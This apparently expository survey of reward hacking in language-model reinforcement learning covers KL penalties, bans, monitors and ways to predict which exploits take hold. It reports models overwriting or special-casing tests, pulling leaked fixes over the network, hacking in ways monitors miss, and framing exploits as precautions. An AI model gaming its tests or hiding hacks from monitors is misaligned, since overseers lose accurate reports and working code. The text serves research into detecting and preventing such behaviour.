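# Reward hacking that stays within the limits set on training

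## How a hack can satisfy a constraint on training

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in training without doing the intended task, as when a coding model rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. Developers can respond by fixing the reward, with better tests or more careful graders. They can also leave the reward alone and use process constraints, which restrict how the model learns, acts or reasons. These constraints are most appealing when nobody knows all the flaws in the reward or when fixing them would be too expensive, but a response can satisfy a constraint and still be a hack.

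The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests attempted it some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. The institute takes this as a sign that cheating depends on the details of a model's training, not only on its ability.

### Learning from a score

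Developers first train a language model to predict text, much of it from the internet, and then train it with reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt, such as a bug to fix, and produces several responses. A grader gives each response a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process repeats with new prompts. The model can be described as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and reinforcement learning is a search for a policy with a high average score.

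One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same prompt. DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025). Each response's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (*Range-GRPO*, 2026). The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

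This procedure doesn't check why a response scored well, which matters because the score is always a stand-in for the quality it is meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort the graders by where their judgments come from. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and reduces many context-dependent preferences to one number. An AI judge has its own blind spots. An automatic checker, such as unit tests for a program, is objective but narrow, since it checks only the result and not how the model produced it.

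The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, and the true reward is how well the model does the intended task. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls the true reward an idealisation because developers can only estimate it, through independently written tests or expert review, which have flaws of their own.

An agent can score highly without doing the task its designers intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of a boat-racing game in which the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, on fire and crashing into other boats. Its average score was 20 percent above that of human players, though it never finished the race. Coding agents have simpler options. The programming problems in the *EvilGenie* benchmark (Gabor, Lynch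 and Rosenfeld, 2025) let an agent hardcode the answers to the test cases or edit the test files.

Definitions of reward hacking differ slightly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal one, which depends on whether the proxy and the true reward ever rank two policies in opposite orders. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) counts any behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Wahi points out that a test of this kind can miss exploits that are present from the start of training, or that raise the score without changing the quality of the work. Defining reward hacking as scoring well without doing the task covers those cases too.

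### What developers restrict

Many process constraints act on behaviour. The usual method compares the model with a reference model, normally the same model before reinforcement learning, and charges for the difference. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, training maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where the KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving.

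Other methods constrain the weight updates. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a short warm-up on clean data supplies a set of trusted directions, and the method projects each later update onto them. More familiar methods restrict actions and planning. Developers can block a command, close off a file, or reduce how far ahead training counts consequences. To constrain the reasoning, they can use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and not only its final answer.

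Developers can also use a monitor, which is any automatic check that flags suspected hacking. They can reduce the reward for flagged responses, which is called a penalty, or leave those responses out of the update, which is called screening. The training described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a penalty. A judge model examined code that had passed the tests, and submissions it classed as successful hacks received zero reward. The developers also evaluated each submission in a separate environment, so that tampering with the solver's environment could not directly affect the grading. Training runs often combine several limits in this way.

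A constraint's permitted region is the set of policies, updates or reasoning traces that it allows or leaves unpenalised. The border can be hard, as when a filter blocks a command outright, or soft, as with a KL penalty, which allows any distance from the reference model but penalises larger distances more. How far the model moves from the reference then depends on how much extra reward it can gain by doing so.

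### The best score in a smaller set

Suppose a constraint restricts training to a subset of the policies it could otherwise reach. The highest proxy reward in the subset cannot exceed the highest in the full set, because the full set includes every policy in the subset. Wahi likewise states that as the permitted distance from the starting model grows, the best attainable proxy reward can rise or stay level but never fall.

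This inequality concerns only the proxy reward, so it places no condition on the true reward of the policy that scores best. Training within the constraint still favours the permitted policy with the highest proxy reward, and that policy does the task as intended only if no permitted hack scores higher than doing so.

In a hypothetical example, a model must fix a program, and its reward depends on a set of tests. It can respond in three ways.

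| Response | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the tests so that they always pass | 1.0 | 0 |
| Special-case the visible tests, returning the expected answers without solving the problem | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Work honestly on the program | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Without any limit, overwriting the tests gets the highest training score, 1.0, but has a true value of 0. If the developers ban overwriting, special-casing gets the highest score, 0.95, with a true value of 0.1. Honest work scores highest only when they ban both, and its score and true value are both 0.6. Banning both is therefore the only constraint that works, but it also produces the worst-looking training curve, so a developer who watched only the score might well undo it.

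The arithmetic of GRPO shows how a hack that is still allowed can come to dominate. Suppose the developers have banned overwriting, and the model produces four responses to one prompt, three honest and one that special-cases the tests. The average reward is 0.6875. The special-casing response gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each honest response gets about −0.58. The update therefore makes honest work less likely, although no rule forbids it. If all four responses had been honest and scored 0.6, every advantage would have been zero, and the group's rewards would not have changed the model's behavior.

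To survive, a hack must lie inside the permitted region, and training must be able to find it. A model that never tries special-casing during training will not learn it from reward, regardless of the scores in the table. The argument therefore shows only that a hack can survive, not that one will. Wahi similarly distinguishes the policies that a method can represent from those that its optimiser finds.

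A tighter limit does not always help either, because a hack can be close to where the model started. Wahi shows this with exact calculations on a toy problem with five possible outputs and no language model, applying the same restriction with two proxies that overrate different outputs. The starting distribution has an average true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, strong unrestricted optimisation raises the true reward to a peak of about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40, while the restricted method ends at 0.60. When the proxy instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, the restricted method ends with a proxy reward of 0.87 but a true reward of 0.04, far below its starting point.

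The constraint itself may also be inaccurate. When an imperfect classifier decides which responses are acceptable, some bad ones get through, and choosing the top score can favour those. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, calculated the probability of an unsafe result from a system that samples many responses, filters them and returns the highest-scoring one left. If 1 percent of all samples are unsafe responses that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, the probability is at least 63 percent with 100 samples and at least 99 percent with 500. These figures do not transfer directly to training, which changes the model as it goes, but the same mechanism applies because training also favours the highest-scoring responses that pass the filter. A filter's average accuracy is a poor guide to how often it errs on those responses.

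### Nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, made this argument early on in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. He claims that if programmers add a penalty to rule out the option a system judges best, the next-best option may be a very similar one that just escapes the penalty. In his example, an AI with the goal of producing human happiness starts planning to give people heroin. When the programmers penalise heroin, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise the other prohibited drugs, it considers inventing a new one. It later plans to have a separate machine administer the drug, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign.

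Yudkowsky gives three preconditions. The system must be searching in some way, so that when one option is blocked it finds others that meet the same criterion. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list every option close to the blocked one, as is true of chemistry but not of noughts and crosses. And the system must lack an exact measure of what people value, since otherwise no patches would be needed. Reinforcement learning on code or open-ended text plausibly meets all three.

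When a behaviour is banned, maximisation picks the best-scoring behaviour that remains, which could be completely different. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that the replacement is likely to be similar, because the system attempted the banned behaviour for its high score and similar behaviours probably score well too. There is some evidence for this in language models. In the simulated regulations of *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), exploits adapted to the wording of each patch but kept their underlying structure.

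Yudkowsky concluded that AI systems should use only approved strategies, rather than any strategy that hasn't been banned. Limiting a model's distance from a trusted model follows that advice more closely than bans do. But an approved region can contain a hack from the outset, as Wahi's second proxy shows.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that the argument was sound but objected that it concerned designs nobody sensible would build. A system that maximises some explicit quantity, minus an ad hoc penalty for known bad solutions, seemed to him doomed for many reasons. Yudkowsky replied that he expected other designs to also end up maximising something over a rich space. Training practice has since moved towards the case that Christiano thought unlikely. A training run that rewards passing tests and gives zero to whatever a judge flags has much the same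 form, except that the training process does the maximising and the finished model need not have the score as its goal.

Armstrong's own reply is more hopeful. He imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, and the robot breaks a blue one. The owner forbids that too, and it breaks a red one. The robot could treat these rules as examples and learn that it should not break vases, instead of obeying each rule literally. More ambitiously, a system might infer prohibitions that nobody had written down from rules such as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings". Armstrong left open whether this can work, and worried that the system might learn to manipulate the human instead.

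A commenter on the post suggested that neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, which should favour "don't break vases" over a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the unwanted rule is the complicated one. If a person presses a button to give reward, "reward comes from the button" may be the simplest rule that fits. Only experiments can settle whether punishing a few exploits teaches a coding model "solve the problem" or "avoid what the checker recognises".

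### Prevented, delayed, replaced or hidden

When developers add a constraint and then detect fewer hacks, there are at least four possible explanations. Hacking may have stopped because no hack the model can find in training still earns more reward than honest work. The model may be learning the same exploit more slowly. It may have switched to a different exploit. Or it may still be hacking in a way that is harder to detect.

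Delay is the easiest outcome to mistake for success, since a short training run can end before the hack appears. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, confining updates to trusted directions slowed the rise of the exploited proxy reward and kept the true reward much more stable throughout training. This was a benefit for the length of the run, but a slower rise doesn't show what would happen in a longer one.

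Agents in games have long replaced blocked hacks with new ones. Dharna and colleagues describe a hide-and-seek simulation in which the hiders learned to run away forever behind a wall they carried. After the researchers enclosed the playing area, the agents went through several rounds of legitimate strategy. Then the seekers learned to surf on boxes through a quirk of the physics engine, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the new walls. The new hack can also be worse than the original. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Rogero (2026) argues that agents often escalate when one way of cheating closes, in at least one case to coordinated cyberattacks.

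Replacement can be followed by prevention in a single project. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes coding agents at the Chinese developer Qwen that could recover the correct fixes from leaked project history. Later in reinforcement learning, the agents found many new ways to get the same information over the network. They needed network access for legitimate work, so the team blocked only the combination of a repository link and a network command. Manual inspection then suggested that the hacking was "effectively eliminated". This is good evidence about the leak the team was looking for, but weaker evidence about other kinds of exploits.

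Hidden hacking is a particular danger when training uses a monitor. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalising flagged responses or filtering them out minimised the hacking that the monitor could detect, but high rates of undetectable hacking remained. The outcomes can also occur together. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), telling coding models not to hack delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often presented the exploit as a precaution against reward hacking.

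## Estimating which exploits a constraint leaves open

Developers can estimate part of the risk of reward hacking before training starts by working out which known exploits fit inside the permitted region, how far the model would have to move to reach them, and how often training is likely to reward them. They have to wait until training is over to say for certain whether the constraint prevented hacking, delayed it or hid it.

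### Hackability depends on the set of policies

Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between two reward functions and a set of policies. Write proxy(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π, and true(π) for its average true reward. For a language model, as in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), both averages run over the prompts and the model's responses to them. The two rewards are hackable relative to a set if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

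proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable relative to it.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each room at one point, but the proxy gives a point only for the attic. The two rewards rank only one pair of the eight possible policies in opposite orders. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. A rule against cleaning only the attic would therefore make the rewards unhackable, but a rule against leaving all three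 rooms dirty would not, because it would still allow both policies in that pair.

A rule against cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen would also make the rewards unhackable, even though it removes the better of the two policies. The definition compares policies only with others in the set, so a constraint can satisfy it by excluding good policies.

Skalse and colleagues prove that shrinking the set of allowed policies does not help if the smaller set still contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This result covers the set of all policies that score close to the best on the proxy and the set of all nearly deterministic policies. It also covers a KL limit around a reference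 model that gives every action some probability, because any limit above zero allows small changes in every direction. Tightening the KL limit can reduce the damage from hacking, but it cannot make an imperfect proxy unhackable in this strict sense.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that nearly any set and any true reward have an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't simply copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition. If each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. The theorem guarantees only that some such proxy exists, and a developer's own test suite may not be one.

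The definition's strictness also limits its practical use. A trivial disagreement between the proxy and the true reward over how two policies rank counts as much as a disastrous one, even if training would never visit either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the reference policy and the best policy under a repaired proxy, and proves that the proxy is unhackable relative to that pair. This guarantee is much weaker but closer to what most developers want to know, which is whether training will leave them with a worse model than they started with.

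### Smaller regions and shorter distances

Wahi measures the disagreement by the gap, the average proxy reward minus the average true reward, and asks how large it can become. If one permitted region lies entirely inside another, the smaller region's maximum gap cannot exceed the larger region's, and the same is true of the maximum proxy reward.

This ordering applies only when one region lies inside the other. Halving a KL budget produces a region inside the original, as does adding a second ban to a first. A ban on editing tests and a KL limit each allow policies that the other excludes, so the argument does not establish which is safer.

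Distance from the reference model does provide an upper bound. If the proxy's error on any single response always lies within a range of width M, then training can change the gap by at most

M × √(KL / 2)

If a proxy never underrates a response and both rewards range from 0 to 1, M is 1. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats then allows the gap to grow by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1, the full width of the scale, so it rules nothing out.

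Upper bounds don't reliably rank regions by how exploitable they are. Wahi shows this with a model that has three possible outputs, all equally likely at first. All three are worthless, but the proxy gives a full point to the second. One region contains the starting model and a policy 0.280 nats away that mostly produces the first output. Another contains the starting model and a policy only 0.013 nats away that produces the second output 40 percent of the time. The largest gap between proxy score and true value is one third in the first region and 0.4 in the second. The first region extends about twenty times as far but is less exploitable, because its more distant policy produces the overrated output less often than the starting model does.

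### What a hack costs in KL

Developers can do a more specific calculation for an exploit they already know about. If the reference model uses the exploit in a share p of its responses, and training raises that share to q, then the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model is at least

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same bound for the KL divergence needed to raise a model's success rate on maths problems. The bound comes from sorting every possible response into two bins, one for hacks and one for everything else. Merging responses into bins discards information, which can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions. The expression above is the divergence that remains after this merging, so it is the minimum for the full distributions. Training reaches exactly this minimum if it changes only the total probability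 of each bin, and exceeds it if it also changes the relative probabilities of responses within a bin.

In one coding environment, the small open model Qwen3-4B hacked in 0.09 percent of its responses before training and in about 79 percent after training without any intervention. The first term of the formula is about 5.35 and the second about −0.33, so the change required a KL divergence of at least 5.0 nats per response. If the model had started with a hacking rate of 10 percent, reaching 79 percent would have required at least 1.3 nats. Raising an honest solve rate from 20 to 35 percent can require as little as 0.06 nats.

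The formula also gives the highest rate that a fixed KL budget allows.

| Behaviour | Starting rate | Highest rate at 0.1 nats | Highest rate at 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare exploit | 0.09% | 3.6% | 22% |
| Common exploit | 10% | 26% | 69% |
| Honest solution | 20% | 40% | 86% |

A KL limit of 0.1 nats would leave room for the honest improvement and keep the rare exploit below 4 percent of responses, but the common exploit could more than double. Such a limit therefore restricts rare exploits far better than common ones. If the starting model already special-cases visible tests in a tenth of its responses, a limit tight enough to stop this from becoming more common would also block much of the honest improvement.

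Developers usually measure KL as an average over prompts, so a limit on it can still allow a hack that is confined to one type of task. If a model's hacking rate rose from 0.09 percent to 79 percent on one prompt in a hundred, and nothing else changed, the model would use only about 0.05 nats of the average budget, which is less than the honest improvement uses.

The starting rate can also be hard to measure. If an exploit never appears in 4,000 independent samples, its rate is below 0.075 percent with 95 percent confidence, but it could be far lower. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates without waiting for the exploit to turn up by chance. It fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits, used the copy's reasoning to begin the original model's responses, and then corrected for how unlikely the original model was to produce those openings. Early in training, the method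 underestimated the absolute exploit rates by orders of magnitude. Such underestimates are dangerous because they make an exploit seem harder to reach within the constraint than it is.

An exploit that is rare at first can still become common, as the rise from 0.09 to 79 percent shows. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on how well developers specify the reward.

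### Which exploit training finds first

Many training runs use a weak KL penalty or none, which may leave several exploits within reach. The developer then needs to know which one training will reinforce. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts this from two rates measured before training. The model's propensity is how often it already produces an exploit, and the grader's false-positive rate is how often it accepts that exploit as correct. The product of these two rates and the number of responses in a training step, which the paper calls exposure, is the expected number of times per step that training rewards the exploit.

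Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, another small open model, using maths problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from an LLM judge that compared the model's answer with a reference answer, and there was no KL penalty. Judges like this sometimes accept responses that contain no mathematics, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct. They worked with 14 known patterns of this kind.

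The patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model, which was too rare to study. So the team added them through a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the fine-tuning examples, and the team rotated these percentages so that every pattern appeared at each one. This let them change the model's propensity to produce a pattern without changing any judge's false-positive rates.

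An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges in total. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. The team then planted two patterns at a time, chosen so that the one with the higher exposure scored lower on one of exposure's two components. In one of these runs, the model produced the first pattern in 2.1 percent of its responses and the judge accepted it 61 percent of the time, which gave about 3.3 rewards per step. The model produced the second pattern in only 0.6 percent of its responses and the judge accepted it 90 percent of the time, which gave about 1.35 rewards per step. The first pattern won at step 60, compared with a predicted step of 82. The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs of this kind.

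Exposure has a smaller advantage over auditing the judge alone when predicting whether a pattern gets exploited at all. It ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for the false-positive rate alone. Measuring propensity mostly helps predict which of several weaknesses will matter first.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. The model exploited one judge in all three runs on hard problems, even though that judge was 97.9 percent accurate on the model's ordinary answers. It exploited a judge with 93.3 percent accuracy in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge also accepted the planted patterns more often.

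Every successful exploit arose on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so an accepted exploit receives a larger advantage when most of the others fail. Lyu and colleagues calculate that this advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. A formula in *Mining or Synthesis?* shows that false passes also make up a larger share of all passes when problems are harder. If the grader wrongly passes one failed attempt in a hundred, about 1 percent of passing responses are false when the model solves half of its problems, and about half are false when it solves only 1 percent. Developers who choose harder problems so that the model learns more from a run therefore also increase the influence of its hacks.

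Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of a ban in four more runs, automatically rejecting one pattern in each and recording a new prediction before training. An exploit took hold in all four runs, and exposure correctly predicted which one in three. In the fourth, the predicted pattern did not grow because the judge accepted it only slightly more often than the model's average response (30 percent versus 26 percent). Two of the bans removed the pattern that had become the exploit in the original run, but they delayed the first successful exploit by only 10 and 20 steps.

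Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern later replaced the first, although its initial exposure was lower than that of any pattern that won a run. Once the first exploit fills most of a group of responses, its reward largely sets the average against which GRPO compares each response. A pattern that the judge accepts more often can then become more common, provided the model still produces it occasionally. A developer who bans the exploit at the top of the list should therefore also check the lower-ranked patterns with the highest acceptance rates.

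### When hacking takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to forecast when hacking will begin under a training recipe that nobody has run yet. They define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks.

For each prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities that a response will be correct, a hack or something else, without using the model's weights. At each simulated step, it draws responses from these probabilities and compares their rewards within each prompt, as GRPO does. It then adjusts the probabilities for every prompt. The sizes of these adjustments are estimated from a few real "reference" runs, including how much a rewarded hack on one prompt raises the probability of hacking on others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of likely times for hacking to begin.

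Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs on programming problems with one of two loopholes, which let the model either replace the function that tested its code or hardcode the answers to visible examples. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. The recipes varied the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem.

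The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average, and the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the recipes was 0.85. When Deng and colleagues instead used five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five, the average error was 23.5 percent and the correlation was 0.67. The reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total and a single run of the larger model took about 49, so the simulator saves compute when a developer has three or more recipes to compare.

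These averages include one recipe, of the eight, for which both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never reached the threshold and the scoring assigns such runs the final step as their onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is about 12.9 percent. The simulator was also less reliable for early onsets, which matter most to someone deciding when to stop a run. For three of the eight recipes, it was worse than the five real runs at estimating the point by which a fifth of runs would have reached the threshold.

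Deng and colleagues used the simulator to select four orderings of the training problems, then tested them in real runs. Hacking became dominant 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orderings, and the rate of correct, honest solutions before onset was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, tended to make hacking start earlier. So did sampling more responses per problem, which gives a rare exploit more chances to appear. *Mining or Synthesis?* found a similar effect of sampling in a maths dataset with a fifth of the reference answers deliberately corrupted. The model matched the wrong answers 4.3 percent of the time with two attempts per problem and 28.1 percent of the time with sixteen.

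A starting rate seems to be better for ranking the exploits available to one model than for forecasting how long a particular run will go before hacking takes hold. Lyu and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed and compared exploits that mostly competed within the same run. They found that exploits with higher exposure took hold sooner, and that the time this took was nearly inversely proportional to exposure. But Deng and colleagues, who compared different starting models and recipes, found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate could take longer to reach onset.

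### What the predictions leave out

Neither study shows how well its method would work under a strict process constraint. Lyu and colleagues used no KL penalty. The default penalty in *SimHack* was 0.001 per nat, so a shift of 5 nats would subtract only 0.005 from the training objective. By comparison, passing the tests earned 3 points of reward before GRPO rescaled it. None of the eight test recipes changed that penalty. A developer who plans to use a tight limit would need reference runs under a similar one.

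Both methods also depend on recognising the exploit in advance. Lyu and colleagues could calculate exposure only for their 14 patterns, and a larger model may find others. *SimHack* needs a detector to label the hacks in its reference runs, and those runs must draw on the same pool of problems as the planned run. If the detector misses an exploit, the simulator treats it as correct work or an ordinary failure, so a prediction that hacking will start late applies only to the known exploit.

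Neither team trained a model against an imperfect monitor. A penalty from such a monitor changes which versions of an exploit earn a reward, so training can favour versions that were too rare to notice in the starting model and that the detector used for the forecast would also miss.

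## Keeping behaviour close to a trusted model

The most common process constraint is the KL penalty, which subtracts β units of reward for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model. If β is 0.1, a change in behaviour that adds 2 nats improves the penalised reward only if it raises the average proxy reward by more than 0.2. Developers can also set a fixed limit, such as 10 nats, and let training maximise the proxy reward within it.

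### What the penalty changes

The penalised objective has an exact solution. In the best policy, the probability of each response to a prompt is proportional to

reference probability × exp(proxy reward / β)

In the earlier coding example, special-casing the tests scored 0.95 and honest work scored 0.6. With β at 1, the best policy's odds of special-casing over honest work are only 1.4 times the reference model's. They are 33 times the reference model's with β at 0.1, and about 1,100 times with β at 0.05. If the reference model special-cases once for every hundred honest attempts, the best policy with β at 0.1 does so about once for every three.

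With a pass/fail reward, a hack that passes scores the same as a correct answer, so the formula multiplies the probability of both by the same amount. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that hacks therefore make up the same share of accepted answers under the best policy as under the reference model, on every prompt and for any value of β. Suppose the reference model hacks in 1 percent of its responses to a prompt, solves the problem honestly in 19 percent and fails in the rest. With β at 0.5, the best policy hacks in 3.2 percent and solves the problem honestly in 61.6 percent. Hacks are still one in twenty of the accepted answers, but they are about three times as common among all responses.

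Real training departs from this ideal because a model uses the same weights for every prompt. Li and colleagues studied the effect in a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that did single-digit multiplication. Their checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer on each of 64 prompts. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every prompt, training reduced the wrong answers' share of accepted answers, because training on the other 63 prompts discouraged each one. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every prompt, training with GRPO raised that share by 66 percentage points on average.

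A KL penalty pulls the share of hacks back towards the reference model's, whether training was raising or lowering it, so the penalty is harmful if training was already reducing the hacks. When each prompt had a different wrong answer, raising the penalty's weight β to 0.3 cancelled the reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. If larger models behave similarly, the penalty should be most useful against exploits that work on many tasks, such as editing the test file.

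Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained a language model against one reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. As training moved the language model away from its reference, the true reward first rose and then fell. In their experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the true reward at any given distance from the reference, and had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

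### Rare but enormous errors

Whether a KL penalty can protect the true reward depends partly on how likely large errors in the proxy are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is light-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls at least exponentially as t grows, as it does for a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if that chance falls more slowly than any exponential.

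Suppose that the chance of an error above t is t^−2, which is heavy-tailed. The reference model then produces an error above 1,000,000 once in a trillion responses. Now raise the probability of these responses to 0.001 and scale down all the others to make room. The mean proxy reward rises by at least about 1,000, since each of these responses adds more than a million. The KL divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001 / 10^−12) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats

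The policy can do even better by producing larger errors less often. Errors above a billion, with a probability of one in a million, also add at least 1,000 to the mean but increase the KL divergence by only about 0.00003 nats. Such policies can meet any KL limit above zero, and their gain in measured reward can outweigh the KL penalty for any positive β. Their true reward can be no better than the reference model's, because they behave almost exactly like it except on the rare responses with enormous errors.

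With a light tail, the same move requires a much larger KL divergence. If the chance of an error above t is e^−t, putting a probability of 0.001 on errors above a million takes about 1,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that a limit on KL then limits how far the average can move. They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, gradually weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's average true reward grow without bound.

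The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies exist within the limit, but training might not find them. In the example, a model would need about a trillion responses to produce the error once by chance. A bounded reward prevents this failure, so it cannot happen when the reward is the fraction of tests passed. Clipping an unbounded reward has the same effect but can cause new problems. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid very large losses if its reward were clipped.

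They also tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. On 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed. On random text, the smaller model's scores also looked light-tailed, but the larger model's were ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Using the best sequence they found in 1 percent of responses would add 13.35 nats of divergence from the trusted model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find more extreme scores.

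A light-tailed reward model can still be unsafe, because its error may depend on the quality of the response. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible responses perfectly but makes large random errors, averaging zero, on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre responses that the model happens to overrate. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

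### When the reference model is only an imitation

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference model, which is usually trained to imitate human text or behaviour. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never do something, but the imitator does it once in 22,000 episodes. A policy that always does it has a KL divergence of only about 10 nats from the imitator, but an infinite KL divergence from the people.

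They argue that this gap is hard to avoid. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator doesn't have enough evidence to determine what a person would do, so it has to leave some probability on actions the person would never take. Reinforcement learning can then amplify whichever of those actions earns the most reward. A policy that gets nearly the maximum reward often has a short description, such as "take whatever action leads to the most reward", so an imitator that favours simple explanations should be especially unlikely to rule it out.

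Their Theorem 1 makes the argument precise for an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. When something happens for the first time, some policy achieves nearly the maximum reward with limited KL divergence from the imitator. That divergence depends on how long a program must be to describe the event, the reward and one further number. It doesn't depend directly on how much human behaviour the imitator has seen or how safe that behaviour was.

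The proof pairs each explanation of the human data with a second one that makes the same predictions until the new event occurs, and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Data from before the event fit both equally well, so if the second explanation's program is k bits longer, its weight is at least 2^−k times the first's. The imitator therefore gives the reward-maximising behaviour at least that share of its probability, and a policy that adopts this behaviour diverges from the imitator by at most k bits, or about 0.7k nats.

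More data helps only by making simple new events rarer. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly, and they compare it to the development of self-driving cars, where developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy wrote a student's side of a conversation, and they used reinforcement learning to train an agent to write the teacher's side. The agent's reward was an automatic classifier's score for how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (word fragments). The agent's design guaranteed that it stayed within a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

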